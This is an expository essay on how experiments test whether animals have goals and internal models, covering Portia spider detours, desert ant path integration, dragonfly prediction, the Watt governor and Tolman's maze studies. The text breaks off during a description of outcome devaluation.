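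Injuries can also change how an animal moves. A dung beetle pushes its ball with its long hind legs. E. S. Russell, in the chapter that The Nature Institute reprinted, reports that a beetle that loses them pushes with its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses the middle legs as well, it uses the stumps and the end of its abdomen. A beetle without its front legs is helpless, because it has no substitute for their powerful thrust. These observations show that the beetle has several ways of moving the ball, but not whether it would find its way round a stone.

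### A spider with two routes to choose from

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by creeping up on them in their webs. These spiders have very sharp eyesight and brains small enough to fit on a pinhead. In the wild they sometimes take detours more than a metre long to reach their prey, first moving away from it and losing sight of it.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, built an apparatus to test whether *Portia fimbriata* could choose between a route that led to prey and one that did not. The spider started on top of a wooden cylinder 25 centimetres high. Two aluminium rods stood nearby, each bent into a raised path that began with a vertical pole and ended at a dish. The experimenters hung a dead spider from a human hair as a lure in one dish, chosen at random, and jiggled it with a magnet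 until the test spider turned towards it. *Portia* could see the lure from the top of the cylinder, but after it climbed down, the rim of the dish hid the lure until the spider was climbing the second upright of the correct route. Tarsitano and Jackson recorded the first pole the spider touched as its choice.

They used twelve set-ups. On some routes the spider had to walk away from the lure to reach the correct pole, and on some it had to pass the wrong pole first. They sprayed the lure with adhesive to remove its smell and wiped the apparatus with acetone after each test, in case the last spider had left a trail. Every spider came from the laboratory, had never faced a detour and took the test only once.

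In all twelve set-ups, most of the spiders that chose a pole chose the correct one. The lure's position had a statistically significant effect on the choice in five of the six pairs of set-ups. In the sixth pair, very few spiders chose either pole when the lure was in one of the dishes, so there were too few results to judge the effect.

This result excludes several simple explanations. Hill (1979), in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, had found that other jumping spiders reach prey by heading for an intermediate object they can see. If *Portia* only headed for objects closer to the prey, it would choose the wrong pole whenever the correct one was in the opposite direction. If it climbed the first pole it came to, it would fail whenever the wrong pole came first. A preference for one pole or one direction can't explain the choices either, because in each pair of set-ups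 the rods stayed the same and the choices changed with the lure's position.

The success rates leave out the many spiders that never touched a pole, most of which wandered about on the base and then walked off it. Counting these spiders as errors would have made *Portia* look much less capable. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only 5 of the 64 spiders tested touched a pole, probably because *Portia* is most active early and late in the day. The proportion of spiders that chose a pole varied greatly between set-ups, but Tarsitano and Jackson found no evidence that the success rate did. They suggest that *Portia* attempts a detour only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence.

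The spiders' behaviour after the choice is harder to explain. Of those that chose correctly, 35 per cent gave up before reaching the dish, and another 21 per cent reached it but did not attack. Spiders on the wrong route gave up much more often, and nearly half of them did so at the top of the first pole. The lure was out of sight from there on either route, so its absence from view cannot have been what stopped them. They may have kept some record of its direction and stopped because the path ahead led the wrong way, but Tarsitano and Jackson did not establish what cue they used.

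*The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) reports a later experiment with spiders of fifteen species. Each spider looked from a tower at two boxes, one of which contained prey. Water surrounded the platform under the tower, and these spiders avoid getting wet, so they had to use one of two walkways. After the spider left the tower, the experimenters took the lures away, so the sight or smell of the prey could not have guided it along the way. All fifteen species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. *Arthropod Intelligence*, a review of research on *Portia* by Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), gives the totals as 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, a success rate of 94 per cent.

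### Planning or a scanning rule?

The psychologist Louise Barrett has argued that *Portia* does not plan. As Okasha reports her view, a simple rule determines which way the spider moves at each moment, based on whether it sees horizontal lines. He concludes that explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would be treating it too much like a person.

The two-route experiments are strong evidence against a rule that uses only what the spider sees at each moment of its walk. Tarsitano and Jackson moved the lure from one dish to the other and left the rods where they were. From the ground, the spider saw the same horizontal lines in both cases and could not see the lure, but it tended to choose a different pole depending on which dish held the lure. It must therefore have retained some information from its view on the tower. That information could be much less than a plan of the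 route, since remembering which pole to walk to would be enough.

The rule is more plausible if the spider applies it before it sets off. Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, gave spiders some detours on which one of the two routes had a gap. The spiders looked over both routes and chose the complete one. A scanning rule could produce this choice. If the spider moves its gaze from the prey along a horizontal line and turns back when it reaches a break, it will end up looking mostly along the complete route. It then only has to walk towards the part it has looked at most. It never needs to compare the two journeys or imagine making either one.

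*Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) tested whether the spider *Portia africana* takes a detour only when it has to. The spider looked from a tower at a box that held either prey or pieces of dead leaf. A long walkway always led round to the box. In half of the counted trials with prey, a causeway also ran straight across the water from the front edge of the platform. A wall hid the contents of the box once the spider left the tower. The experimenters counted a choice only if the spider had spent at least four minutes looking at the relevant parts of the scene and then approached an edge directly. Spiders could also leave by a wall at the back.

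| Contents of the box | Causeway | Went to the front edge | Went to the walkway | Left by the back wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaf pieces | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

None of the spiders used a walkway in the leaf trials, where there was no prey, so they were not simply attracted to walkways. In the trials with prey, most spiders took the direct route when it existed, so the detour was not a fixed habit. But without the causeway, 22 of the 60 spiders that tried to reach the prey went to the front edge, where there was only water. Of the 38 that went to the walkway, only 12 completed it within the time limit and without turning back.

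Cross and Jackson think that *Portia* forms a plan on the tower and then acts on it, and that the evidence as a whole does not fit a simple rule. The results do not fit a rule that works only during the walk, but a spider that ran its gaze outwards from the prey could still have produced them. With the causeway in place, its gaze would meet an unbroken surface leading straight to the tower, and without it the only unbroken surface leading there would be the walkway. Seeing prey rather than leaves could start the scanning. Hiding or removing the prey after the spider has left the tower does not exclude this explanation, since the scanning has finished by then.

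An experimenter could separate the two explanations with a route whose horizontal sections are complete but whose vertical pole has a gap too wide to cross. A spider that relied on horizontal lines alone would often choose this route, while one that had checked whether it could walk the whole way would not. An intermediate possibility is that a spider might work out where to begin and deal with the rest when it gets there. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes a later passage in which Tarsitano wrote that *Portia* plans "the initial stage of its detour" by scanning the possible route.

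Some of the disagreement is about which explanation bears the burden of proof. Okasha's discussion favours the simpler mechanism once someone has shown that it could produce the behaviour. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity* recommends starting from what we already know about the animal. *Portia* has unusually good vision, a brain region for learning and memory that is large for an arachnid, and prey that behave in very different ways, all of which give some reason to expect complex cognition. This is a fair argument against assuming that every spider is simple, but it cannot establish which mechanism produces a particular detour.

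Separate evidence indicates that *Portia* remembers something about its prey. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which spiders saw a number of prey from one tower and then climbed a second, opaque tower. During the climb, the experimenters could change the number of prey. Spiders were less likely to finish the detour if one prey had become two, or two had become six. A change from three to six made no detectable difference. The spiders saw the prey again up to 21 minutes after the first view, so they had kept some record of the scene. A scanning rule that supplied only a direction would not explain this, although a spider could remember the number of prey and still use such a rule to choose its route.

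*Portia* can also find another way without planning. The same review describes spiders on a small island in a tray of water, which could leave either by swimming or by leaping and then swimming. The experimenters decided in advance which method would work, then used a plastic scoop to make waves that helped the spider across if it chose that method and washed it back if it chose the other. Spiders that succeeded usually repeated their method at the next stretch of water, and those that failed usually switched. The spiders could not have known beforehand which method would work, so the switching was trial and error. If the only criterion is whether an animal tries something else when its first method fails, these spiders meet it as clearly as those that chose the right walkway at the first attempt.

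### The digger wasp and other failures

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the best-known example of an animal that supposedly cannot change its routine. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls it in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was underground. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre moved the cricket about forty times, and the wasp did the same each time. Philosophers and cognitive scientists later retold the story as proof that behaviour can look purposeful and yet be a blind routine, often implying that the wasp would go on forever.

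In a 2013 review, Fred Keijzer found that retellings of the story had left out some of the evidence. Fabre himself had repeated the experiment with wasps from another colony, and after two or three rounds they took the cricket straight in. Later observers also found that wasps varied. The long repetition did happen, but digger wasps don't always do it.

Even the stubborn wasp showed some persistence, since she fetched the cricket back each time. But she also repeated an inspection she had just made. That is evidence of a rigid step within a flexible sequence, and we can infer little from it about whether she would find another way if a stone blocked the path to her burrow.

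Failures on the cylinder task need to be interpreted with the same care. In a comparison of 36 species of mammals and birds, great apes did best and species with larger brains tended to score better. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws then matched the apes despite having far smaller brains, while parrots did badly even though they have about as many neurons in the relevant part of the brain. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that critics say past experience, body condition, fear of new objects and persistence can all affect the score. A failure is more informative if the experimenter changes one feature of the task and the animal then succeeds. A dog that goes round the fence when the food is further away evidently can find the way, and so can an infant that reaches round an opaque barrier but not a transparent one.

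Passing one of these tests rules out only the explanations that the experiment was designed to exclude. A hen that eventually gets round a fence may have done so by luck, whereas *Portia* cannot have chosen its walkway through practice on the apparatus or by following the prey by sight. Neither result shows that the animal represents its goal, or that it would stop if the food became unattractive. Showing that takes a separate test called outcome devaluation. Whether an animal passes can also depend on when the experimenter stops testing. The parrots that did badly on the cylinder task at first eventually made no errors with repeated testing.

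## What is an internal model, and how simple can it be?

*Portia* may find the right walkway by remembering only which way to set off. Whether that memory counts as an internal model depends on how much we require a model to do.

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, asked how a designer can know, before a bridge is built, that it will bear a train. The designer translates the bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasons with them, and translates the result back into a prediction. Craik, a psychologist, pointed out that machines can go through the same three stages. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it added oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum rose and fell as the water did at a given place. Craik therefore defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process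 it imitates, meaning only that the model works in the same way as the process in whatever respects matter at the time.

Craik suggested that brains contain such models. If an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, it can try out several actions, choose the best, and respond to a situation before it arises. Testing a model ship in a tank has the same advantage, since it costs much less than building several liners to see which sails best.

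Craik proposed that an inner process resembles an outer one, and that the organism uses this resemblance to try out actions. Resemblance alone is very common. Craik noted that a pool emptying and an electrified cat's fur losing its charge run parallel, but the pool has no effect on the cat. Some writers use "model" for any inner state that tracks the world and guides behaviour, while others reserve the word for something that lets an animal compare actions in advance.

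### From a set point to a causal model

The main candidates can be ordered by what they allow a system to do.

| Inner state | What it stands for | What it makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | The value that some quantity should have | Correcting a deviation that a sensor detects now | A thermostat's dial |
| Running estimate | A present fact that the senses are not supplying | Heading for a place that is out of sight | A desert ant's record of where its nest lies |
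| Forward model | The effect that a movement will have | Compensating for the effect before sensing it | A dragonfly's control of its head |
| Map | How several places lie in relation to one another | Finding a new route between any two of them | A driver's knowledge of a town |
| Causal model | What depends on what | Predicting the result of an action nobody has tried | A mechanic's knowledge of an engine |

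An animal can have something lower in the table without having everything above it. For example, it could predict the effects of its own movements without keeping track of where it is. A causal model also differs from one that only predicts accurately. A system that had learned only that rain tends to follow a falling barometer could use the barometer to forecast the weather. With a causal model, it could also predict that pushing the needle back up would not keep the rain away.

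Some animals steer without even a running estimate. Staddon's textbook chapter *Direct Orientation and Feedback* describes maggots that crawl away from light by swinging their heads from side to side and comparing the brightness. If an experimenter turns on a second lamp only when a maggot is facing the darker direction, the maggot can end up crawling towards brighter places. Each turn improves its situation for the moment, but because it has no long-term memory, it cannot detect that its situation is getting worse overall.

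### The desert ant's home vector

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* has a kind of memory that the maggot lacks. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, it searches the Tunisian salt pans for small animals killed by the heat, on winding runs that can cover more than a kilometre. When it finds food, it runs more or less straight back to its nest, although the ground has almost no landmarks.

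Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, explain that the ant continually registers its direction, chiefly from the sky, and the distance it has walked, and combines them into a "home vector" that always points back to the nest. Biologists call this path integration. Suppose that the ant walks a series of straight stretches, the first of length l₁ at an angle φ₁ to due east, and so on. If the nest is at (0, 0), the ant's position is

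P = (Σ lᵢ cos φᵢ, Σ lᵢ sin φᵢ)

and its home vector is −P. An ant that walks 45 metres east, 40 metres north and 15 metres west has walked 100 metres in all. Its position is (30, 40), so its home vector is (−30, −40), which is 50 metres long and points roughly south-west. The ant has no need to remember the three stretches, because the running total is enough. On the way home it goes on adding. After 20 metres it is at (18, 24) and has 30 metres left, and when the total reaches zero it should be at the nest.

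Any process in the ant's nervous system whose state changes as the ant's position changes would have the relation-structure that Craik described, even if the ant does no trigonometry. The best evidence for such a state comes from experiments that make it wrong. Suppose an experimenter picks up our ant at (30, 40) and puts it down 100 metres further east. Its home vector is still (−30, −40), so it should run to (100, 0) and look for its nest there, 100 metres from the real one. An ant following the smell of the nest would not make this mistake.

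*Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* describes an experiment in which ants were moved in this way with different amounts of the vector left. The experimenters caught ants at a feeder, halfway home or just before they entered the nest, so that they had about 8, 4 or 0 metres still to run, and released them somewhere unfamiliar. Ants with some of the vector left ran farther in the homeward direction than ants with none. Ants that already knew a route ran less far than inexperienced ones, so the vector alone did not determine how far they ran.

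An ant makes a more surprising error when someone carries it from the food directly to the nest entrance. Voegeli and colleagues report that it doesn't go in, even though it can smell the nest and other ants are rushing in and out. It runs away from the nest, in the direction that would have taken it home from the food. Our ant would end up near (−30, −40). The total returns to zero only when the ant is inside the nest.

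Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, interfered with the measurement of distance instead. Ants learned to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder, where the experimenters caught them and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut their legs down to stumps. If an ant measures distance by counting strides, and it took 800 strides of 12.5 millimetres to reach the feeder, then stilts that lengthen its stride to 18.75 millimetres will make it walk 15 metres back. In a long test channel, ants with normal legs typically began to search for the nest about 10.2 metres from the release point. Ants on stilts began at about 15.3 metres, and those with the shortest stumps at about 5.75 metres.

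A second test makes it unlikely that the injuries had simply upset the ants. The experimenters put the same ants back in the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants took the same strides on both journeys, and all the groups searched close to the correct distance.

Path integration also accumulates small errors, so an ant that doesn't find the nest where the vector ends searches in widening loops. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* reports that the search is wider after a longer journey. The ant therefore behaves as though its estimate of the nest's position had a margin of error.

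Voegeli and colleagues asked whether ants could combine two such vectors. They trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 metres away at an angle of 45 degrees to the first. With the nest at (0, 0), A is at (4.5, 0) and B at about (4.0, 4.0), so subtracting one vector from the other puts B about 4.1 metres from A. They then removed both feeders and let each ant walk to where A had been. There the ant found a new channel that led towards B in one direction and away from B in the other. Of 60 ants, 40 went towards B before making their first U-turn. Of the ants that knew only feeder A, eight went one way and nine the other.

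Two-thirds is only moderately better than chance, and the ants searched around A before moving on instead of going straight to B. Their errors are more convincing. The channel walls hid most of the sky, which distorts an ant's sense of direction by an amount that depends on the time of day. Voegeli and colleagues used earlier measurements of this distortion to predict when ants would place B too near or too far away, and the ants' searches shifted as predicted.

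Psychologists have usually treated a new shortcut between two familiar places, A and B, as a sign of a mental map, which Edward Tolman thought rats have. Ant behavior suggests that this sign isn't reliable. An ant at A that remembers where B is relative to the nest, and knows its own position, can reach B by walking so as to reduce the difference between the two positions. It doesn't need a record of where A and B lie relative to each other.

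### The dragonfly's prediction

The ant's vector summarises movements the ant has already made, whereas a forward model takes the present state and a command to the muscles and predicts the result. *What's Next*, a paper on planning a robot's actions, explains why fast movement calls for a forward model. Signals take time to travel from the senses and to the muscles, so a controller that waits for feedback is always correcting an error from a moment ago. With a forward model, the controller can use the predicted result before the real feedback arrives. An inverse model works in the other direction, from a desired result to the command that would produce it.

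A dragonfly catches its prey in about half a second. In a study published in *Nature* in 2015, Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues put reflective markers on dragonflies and filmed them with high-speed cameras as they chased a fruit fly or a bead on a pulley. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where the team did the work, the dragonflies did more than respond to the prey's movements. They turned to line up with its flight path even when it was flying steadily, and then came at it from below.

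When a dragonfly turns its body, its prey seems to move, so it has to turn its head to keep the prey in the sharpest part of its vision. If its body is about to turn 20 degrees to the left, and the prey's direction is about to shift 5 degrees to the left, the head has to turn 15 degrees to the right relative to the body. A dragonfly that reacted only to what it saw would start this turn after the image had slipped. The University of Maryland article *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature* reports that the head moved almost perfectly in sync with the motions that would have caused the slip. The researchers concluded that dragonflies predict the effects of both their own motion and their prey's, and use vision mainly to deal with surprises.

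The timing of the dragonfly's head movements is better evidence of an internal model than the interception itself. Dragonflies fly towards the point where their prey will be, but a simple feedback rule can produce this without prediction. A predator will meet its prey if it keeps seeing the prey in the same direction as the distance between them shrinks. It can therefore turn whenever that direction starts to change, without estimating where the prey is going. Engineers call this type of rule proportional navigation, and *Interception by two predatory fly species* uses it to explain how two kinds of fly catch their targets. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a review, reports that dragonflies' paths fit this rule and several others equally well. It also notes that a dragonfly flies fastest forwards, so it has to turn early in the chase whichever method it uses.

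Even the timing is consistent with a very simple model. To compensate for its own turns, the dragonfly could send its neck the opposite of the command it sends its wings. A sense of rotation faster than vision might also help. But neither would predict the prey's motion, so that prediction needs separate evidence from the prediction of the dragonfly's own turns. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* separates the same two predictions in another predator. Its results best fit the hypothesis that fish forecast the target's motion and their own separately, and subtract their own motion to work out how the target is really moving.

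### When is an inner state a model?

Four tests help decide whether an inner state counts as a model. The state should correspond to something and change as that thing changes. The system should use the state, so that a different state would lead to different behaviour. The state should be capable of being wrong, and it should keep guiding behaviour when the system cannot sense the thing it corresponds to.

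The ant's home vector passes all of these tests. It changes as the ant moves, it determines where the ant runs, and it leads a displaced ant to an empty patch of ground. The nest is also out of sight for most of the journey. The dragonfly's prediction is harder to judge on the last test, because the prey was in view in the filmed chases. Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017) recorded from dragonfly neurons that respond to small moving targets (*A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*). The neurons became more sensitive just ahead of the target's path, and the sensitive region spread forwards when the target was briefly hidden. So some trace of where the target should be remains after it disappears, but the recordings don't establish that a hunting dragonfly steers by this trace.

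The test of use matters because an equation can fit a system without describing its parts. Engineers often draw a control system with a set point and a comparator, which subtracts the actual value from the set point. Staddon's counterexample is an electrical capacitor, a pair of plates that store charge. If someone suddenly raises the voltage, current rushes in and then dies away, just as the error does in a well-behaved tracking system. The charges already on the plates repel new ones, which creates negative feedback, but the capacitor has no comparator or set point. To show that a state exists and affects what the system does, an experimenter has to change the state, or change the world while leaving the state alone, as the ant experiments did.

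An old-fashioned thermostat has two relevant inner states, the bend of a metal strip and the dial setting. The strip bends as the room warms, so the bend corresponds to the temperature, and it controls the heater. The bend can also be wrong, since a candle held under the strip can switch the heating off in a cold room. But it fails the fourth test, because it only ever reflects the current temperature of the air around it. The dial setting fails an earlier test. It affects behaviour, but a setting of 20 degrees in a 15-degree room is not an incorrect reading of the room's temperature.

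The philosopher Tim van Gelder made Watt's steam-engine governor the standard example of control without a model. Its case is close to that of the metal strip. If each arm has length l and hangs from a pivot on the central shaft, which turns at a steady rate ω, the arm settles at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g/(lω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 25 centimetres long, the angle is about 37 degrees at 67 turns a minute and about 52 degrees at 76. An engineer could therefore read the speed from the arms, and the arms control the valve, so the first two tests seem to favour a model.

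However, the angle of the arms corresponds exactly to the engine's speed only while that speed is steady. If the engine suddenly speeds up, the arms take time to swing out, and in the meantime their angle matches neither the old speed nor the new one. Calling this mismatch an error adds little to saying that the arms have mass. The angle affects the speed through the valve while the speed affects the angle, so we can fully explain the governor by describing how the two change together, without needing one to stand for the other. If someone disconnects the shaft, the arms drop, and nothing in the governor retains a record of the engine's speed.

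Failing the fourth test doesn't prove that a system represents nothing, since a person looking at a cup surely represents it even though it is in plain view. But a state that passes the test does something that direct contact with the world cannot do, so calling it a model helps to explain the behaviour. The governor's behaviour can be fully explained mechanically, without calling any of its states a model. Whether every successful regulator must contain a model in some mathematical sense is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the proofs assume.

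### Models without goals, and goals without models

Kelvin's tide predictor had a model but no goal, because it gave the height of the water and nothing in it favoured high tide over low. A thermostat is closer to the opposite case. It has a set point, which Staddon observes corresponds closely to the ordinary idea of a goal, but it has no means of working out what the heater will do.

Calling the dial a goal representation doesn't imply that the thermostat wants anything. Okasha describes the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's proposal that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting, and that we extend it to processes that arise from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. The dial resembles a desire because it sets when the device will stop. Unlike most desires, it can't combine with different beliefs to produce different actions, because the thermostat can only switch one heater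 on or off.

The ant shows how the two kinds of state can work together. Voegeli and colleagues report that after an ant reaches home, it keeps its last home vector in long-term memory and can reverse it to return to the food, even several days later. If our ant found food at (30, 40), it can get home by reducing P to zero and return to the food by reducing the difference between P and (30, 40). It updates its running estimate in the same way on both journeys, and only the destination changes. If the ant's nervous system works like this, P is part of its model of the world, and whatever selects the destination serves as a goal representation.

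The remembered position of the food records a fact, that food was at (30, 40), and also becomes the ant's target when the ant sets out to fetch more. An experimenter who found that memory in the ant's brain would still need to know whether it was controlling the ant's steps before concluding what the ant was trying to do at the time.

### Models that look ahead

The philosopher Majid Beni and others have proposed a more demanding criterion. They accept that a cup of tea cooling to room temperature is end-directed in a basic sense, but they argue that the goal-directedness of agents requires a model with temporal depth, meaning one that represents what would happen in the future if the agent acted in different ways. The rate at which tea cools depends only on how much hotter it is than the room at that moment, whereas someone adds cold milk because of how hot the tea would be with and without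 it. Beni and the others exclude evolution for the same reason as the tea, since natural selection acts on existing organisms and does not compare the results of selecting differently.

The proposal uses the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes organisms as keeping their surprise low, where surprise is −log P(o|m) and P(o|m) is the probability that a model m gives to an observation o. Using natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping it low keeps surprise low. An overheated animal can reduce its free energy by revising its estimate of its own temperature or by moving into the shade.

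An agent with a deep model also estimates the future free energy it can expect from each course of action, which is the expected cost minus the information it expects to gain. Sipping the tea carefully has a small expected cost, because it might burn the tongue, but it also reveals how hot the tea is. The criterion therefore covers actions people take to find something out, which a set point does not explain.

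This criterion excludes the thermostat and the governor. It also excludes the ant's home vector, because adding up past movements doesn't involve comparing possible future ones. The dragonfly is harder to classify. It predicts the result of a turn it is already making, a fraction of a second ahead, which is different from comparing that turn with another. *Portia* would qualify if it works out its detour while on the tower, but not if it follows a scanning rule.

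The criterion is a good test for planning, but less clearly a good test for having a goal. An ant that runs 50 metres to its nest is aiming at something in a way that cooling tea is not, even if it never considers running elsewhere. Temporal depth alone is not sufficient for having a goal either. A flood-forecasting program can calculate what would happen if engineers opened each of several sluices, without favouring any of the results. Beni and his co-authors can reply that the program doesn't act on its forecasts, but then having a goal depends on how a system uses its model as well as on how far ahead the model predicts.

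The theory also treats goals as expectations. If a drinker prefers cooler tea, the theory represents this as an expectation that her tea will not burn her, and scalding tea is bad because it would be surprising. The same model then contains both what she wants and what she predicts, which makes it harder to distinguish a goal representation from a model of the world. Someone can expect a painful injection without wanting one, so the theory has to separate expectations that function as preferences from ordinary forecasts.

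Finally, the free energy principle can describe a system as if it were making inferences even when the system contains no such model, just as a diagram with a set point can describe the capacitor, which has none. Beni and his co-authors warn against reading the features of their mathematical models as literal representations of the systems they describe. To find out whether an animal really has a deep model, an experimenter would have to change what one of its actions leads to and see whether the animal chooses differently before it has tried the action again.

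## How can an experiment show that an animal acts on what it expects?

Edward Tolman tried something like this with rats in mazes. Most psychologists of his time thought that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it. A rat that turns left at a corner and finds food becomes more likely to turn left there, without needing to expect food. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, report that supporters of this theory compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman thought instead that rats learn what leads to what and act on the resulting expectations.

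Both theories predict that a rat that runs a maze for food every day will get faster and make fewer mistakes. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to change what the animal should expect without letting it practise the new behaviour.

### Learning a maze without a reward

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze full of blind alleys, as Ormrod (2008) describes in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*. The first group found food at the end every day, and the second never did. The third found nothing for ten days, then found food every day from day 11. The experimenters counted each rat's wrong turns. If learning needs a reward, the third group should have begun learning on day 11 and improved gradually, as the first group had in its first few days.

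Instead, the third group improved almost overnight. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data, each rat ran the maze only once a day, and by day 12 the third group was doing as well as the rats that had always found food. Ormrod adds that this group later outperformed them. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had learned something about the maze that did not show in their behaviour until they had a reason to use it.

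The unrewarded rats did improve a little before day 11, perhaps because the maze contained some minor, unintended reward, such as being lifted out at the end. That could explain the slow improvement, but it doesn't explain the sudden one well. In the simplest version of the switchboard theory, one meal strengthens mainly the turns just before it, so correcting the turns near the start should take many meals.

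Later experiments varied what the rats did before the food appeared. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes one by Karn and Munn, in which some rats explored the maze until they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they happened to be. Two more groups got used to confinement without exploring, and a fifth had no preparation. Once there was food, the rats whose runs had ended at the food site learned fastest, but the other explorers still did better than the rats that had not explored. Neither getting used to confinement nor practice at finishing in the right place can therefore explain the whole benefit.

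Menezes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sutherland and Linggard in which rats had to find a platform hidden under the water in a pool. Beforehand, the experimenters had repeatedly placed some rats on a platform in the correct position, some on one in the wrong position, and some in a different pool in another room. The first group found the platform quickly. The second group was initially slower than the third, which had never seen the pool, but overtook it after learning the correct position. If the early experience had only made the second group familiar with the pool, it should have helped them from the start. Their delay suggests that they were looking for the platform where they expected it to be.

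### The shortcut maze

Tolman's best-known evidence for maps in the head is a shortcut experiment published with B. F. Ritchie and D. Kalish in 1946. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) examines it in detail. The rats learned to reach food by crossing a platform and following a path that turned left, then right, then right again. A lamp behind the food, the only light in the room, shone along the last stretch of the path. After each rat had made five full runs, the experimenters removed the food box, blocked the old path and added 18 new paths that fanned out from the platform. Path 6 led almost directly to where the food had been.

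Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6. The experimenters counted only 12 of the paths, so a rat choosing at random would have taken path 6 about 8 per cent of the time. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, not just which turns to make.

That percentage makes the result look clearer than it is. If a rat took one of six paths that pointed away from the food, the experimenters left out that choice and used its next one. The rats took about three and a half minutes on average to choose, and each explored several paths first. The second most popular path, with 9 rats, was the outermost one on the food's side, which did not lead to the food.

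The most common objection is that the rats might simply have run towards the lamp, which stood behind the food during training and was still there during the test. Tolman's team replied that the lamp's reflector hid it from direct view on the new paths, and that rats attracted by the light should also have chosen the paths on either side of path 6, which they rarely did. But the rats could have looked down several paths and picked the one where the light looked most familiar.

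Later experimenters moved the lamp. In two close copies of the original maze, rats chose paths towards the light no more often than chance. In a circular version, the food and the light were on one side of the platform and the familiar route started on the other. Most rats chose paths next to the familiar route, directly away from the light. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that Tolman's rats were probably not just approaching the lamp, but note that nobody can rule this out because the original experiment never put the lamp and the food in different places.

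The larger problem is that experiments have rarely reproduced the shortcut result. Duvelle and Grieves found 47 experiments in 13 published studies, including the original. The animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent. In 32 per cent they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26 per cent they had no clear preference. Differences in the rats' breed or sex, the amount of training or the smell of earlier rats do not satisfactorily explain why Tolman's result was so different.

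A rat could also take a shortcut by keeping a running total of its own movements, as the desert ant does. Small errors in that total should have led some rats to choose the paths beside path 6, but Tolman's rats chose those less often than chance would predict. The original result is therefore hard to explain on any theory.

Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality and asked 60 people to find a packet of crisps in it. After participants had made seven trips, the researchers closed the old route and offered 18 others. Participants with no light to guide them did not choose the corridor leading straight to the goal. Those who had seen a light above the goal throughout were more likely to head in its direction. When the light had moved before the test, choices followed no clear pattern.

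The participants then pointed to where they thought the goal was. Duvelle and Grieves note that the group that took the shortcut most often was no more accurate at pointing than the others. People can evidently know roughly where something is and still not use that knowledge to choose a path, so failing this test doesn't show that a person or a rat has no map. Duvelle and Grieves think other evidence supports cognitive maps, but they consider this maze a poor way to demonstrate them.

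### Two conditions for acting on an expectation

Mazes have other disadvantages. Dolan and Dayan point out that it is hard to control what an animal sees as it moves around, and that animals may have special mechanisms for dealing with space. Animals also approach things they associate with food, whether or not approaching them produces the food. Many researchers therefore turned to simpler actions, such as pressing a lever.

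Okasha sets out two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for calling such an action goal-directed. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome (the goal criterion) and on the causal link between the action and the outcome (the instrumental criterion). A rat that meets both presses the lever because pressing produces pellets and because it wants pellets now. Both criteria are needed because an animal could want the pellets without connecting them to the lever, or know what the lever does without wanting the pellets.

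Outcome devaluation tests the goal criterion by making a reward unattractive and then checking whether the animal does less of what used to earn it. In a typical version, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat the pellets freely, and gives it an injection that makes it feel sick, repeating this until the rat refuses the pellets. A control rat gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so it still likes the pellets. The experimenter then puts the lever back, but without any pellets to deliver, and counts how often each rat presses it.

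The first rat has had no chance to learn that pressing the lever now leads to something nasty. If it presses less than the control rat, it has apparently combined two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that they are bad.

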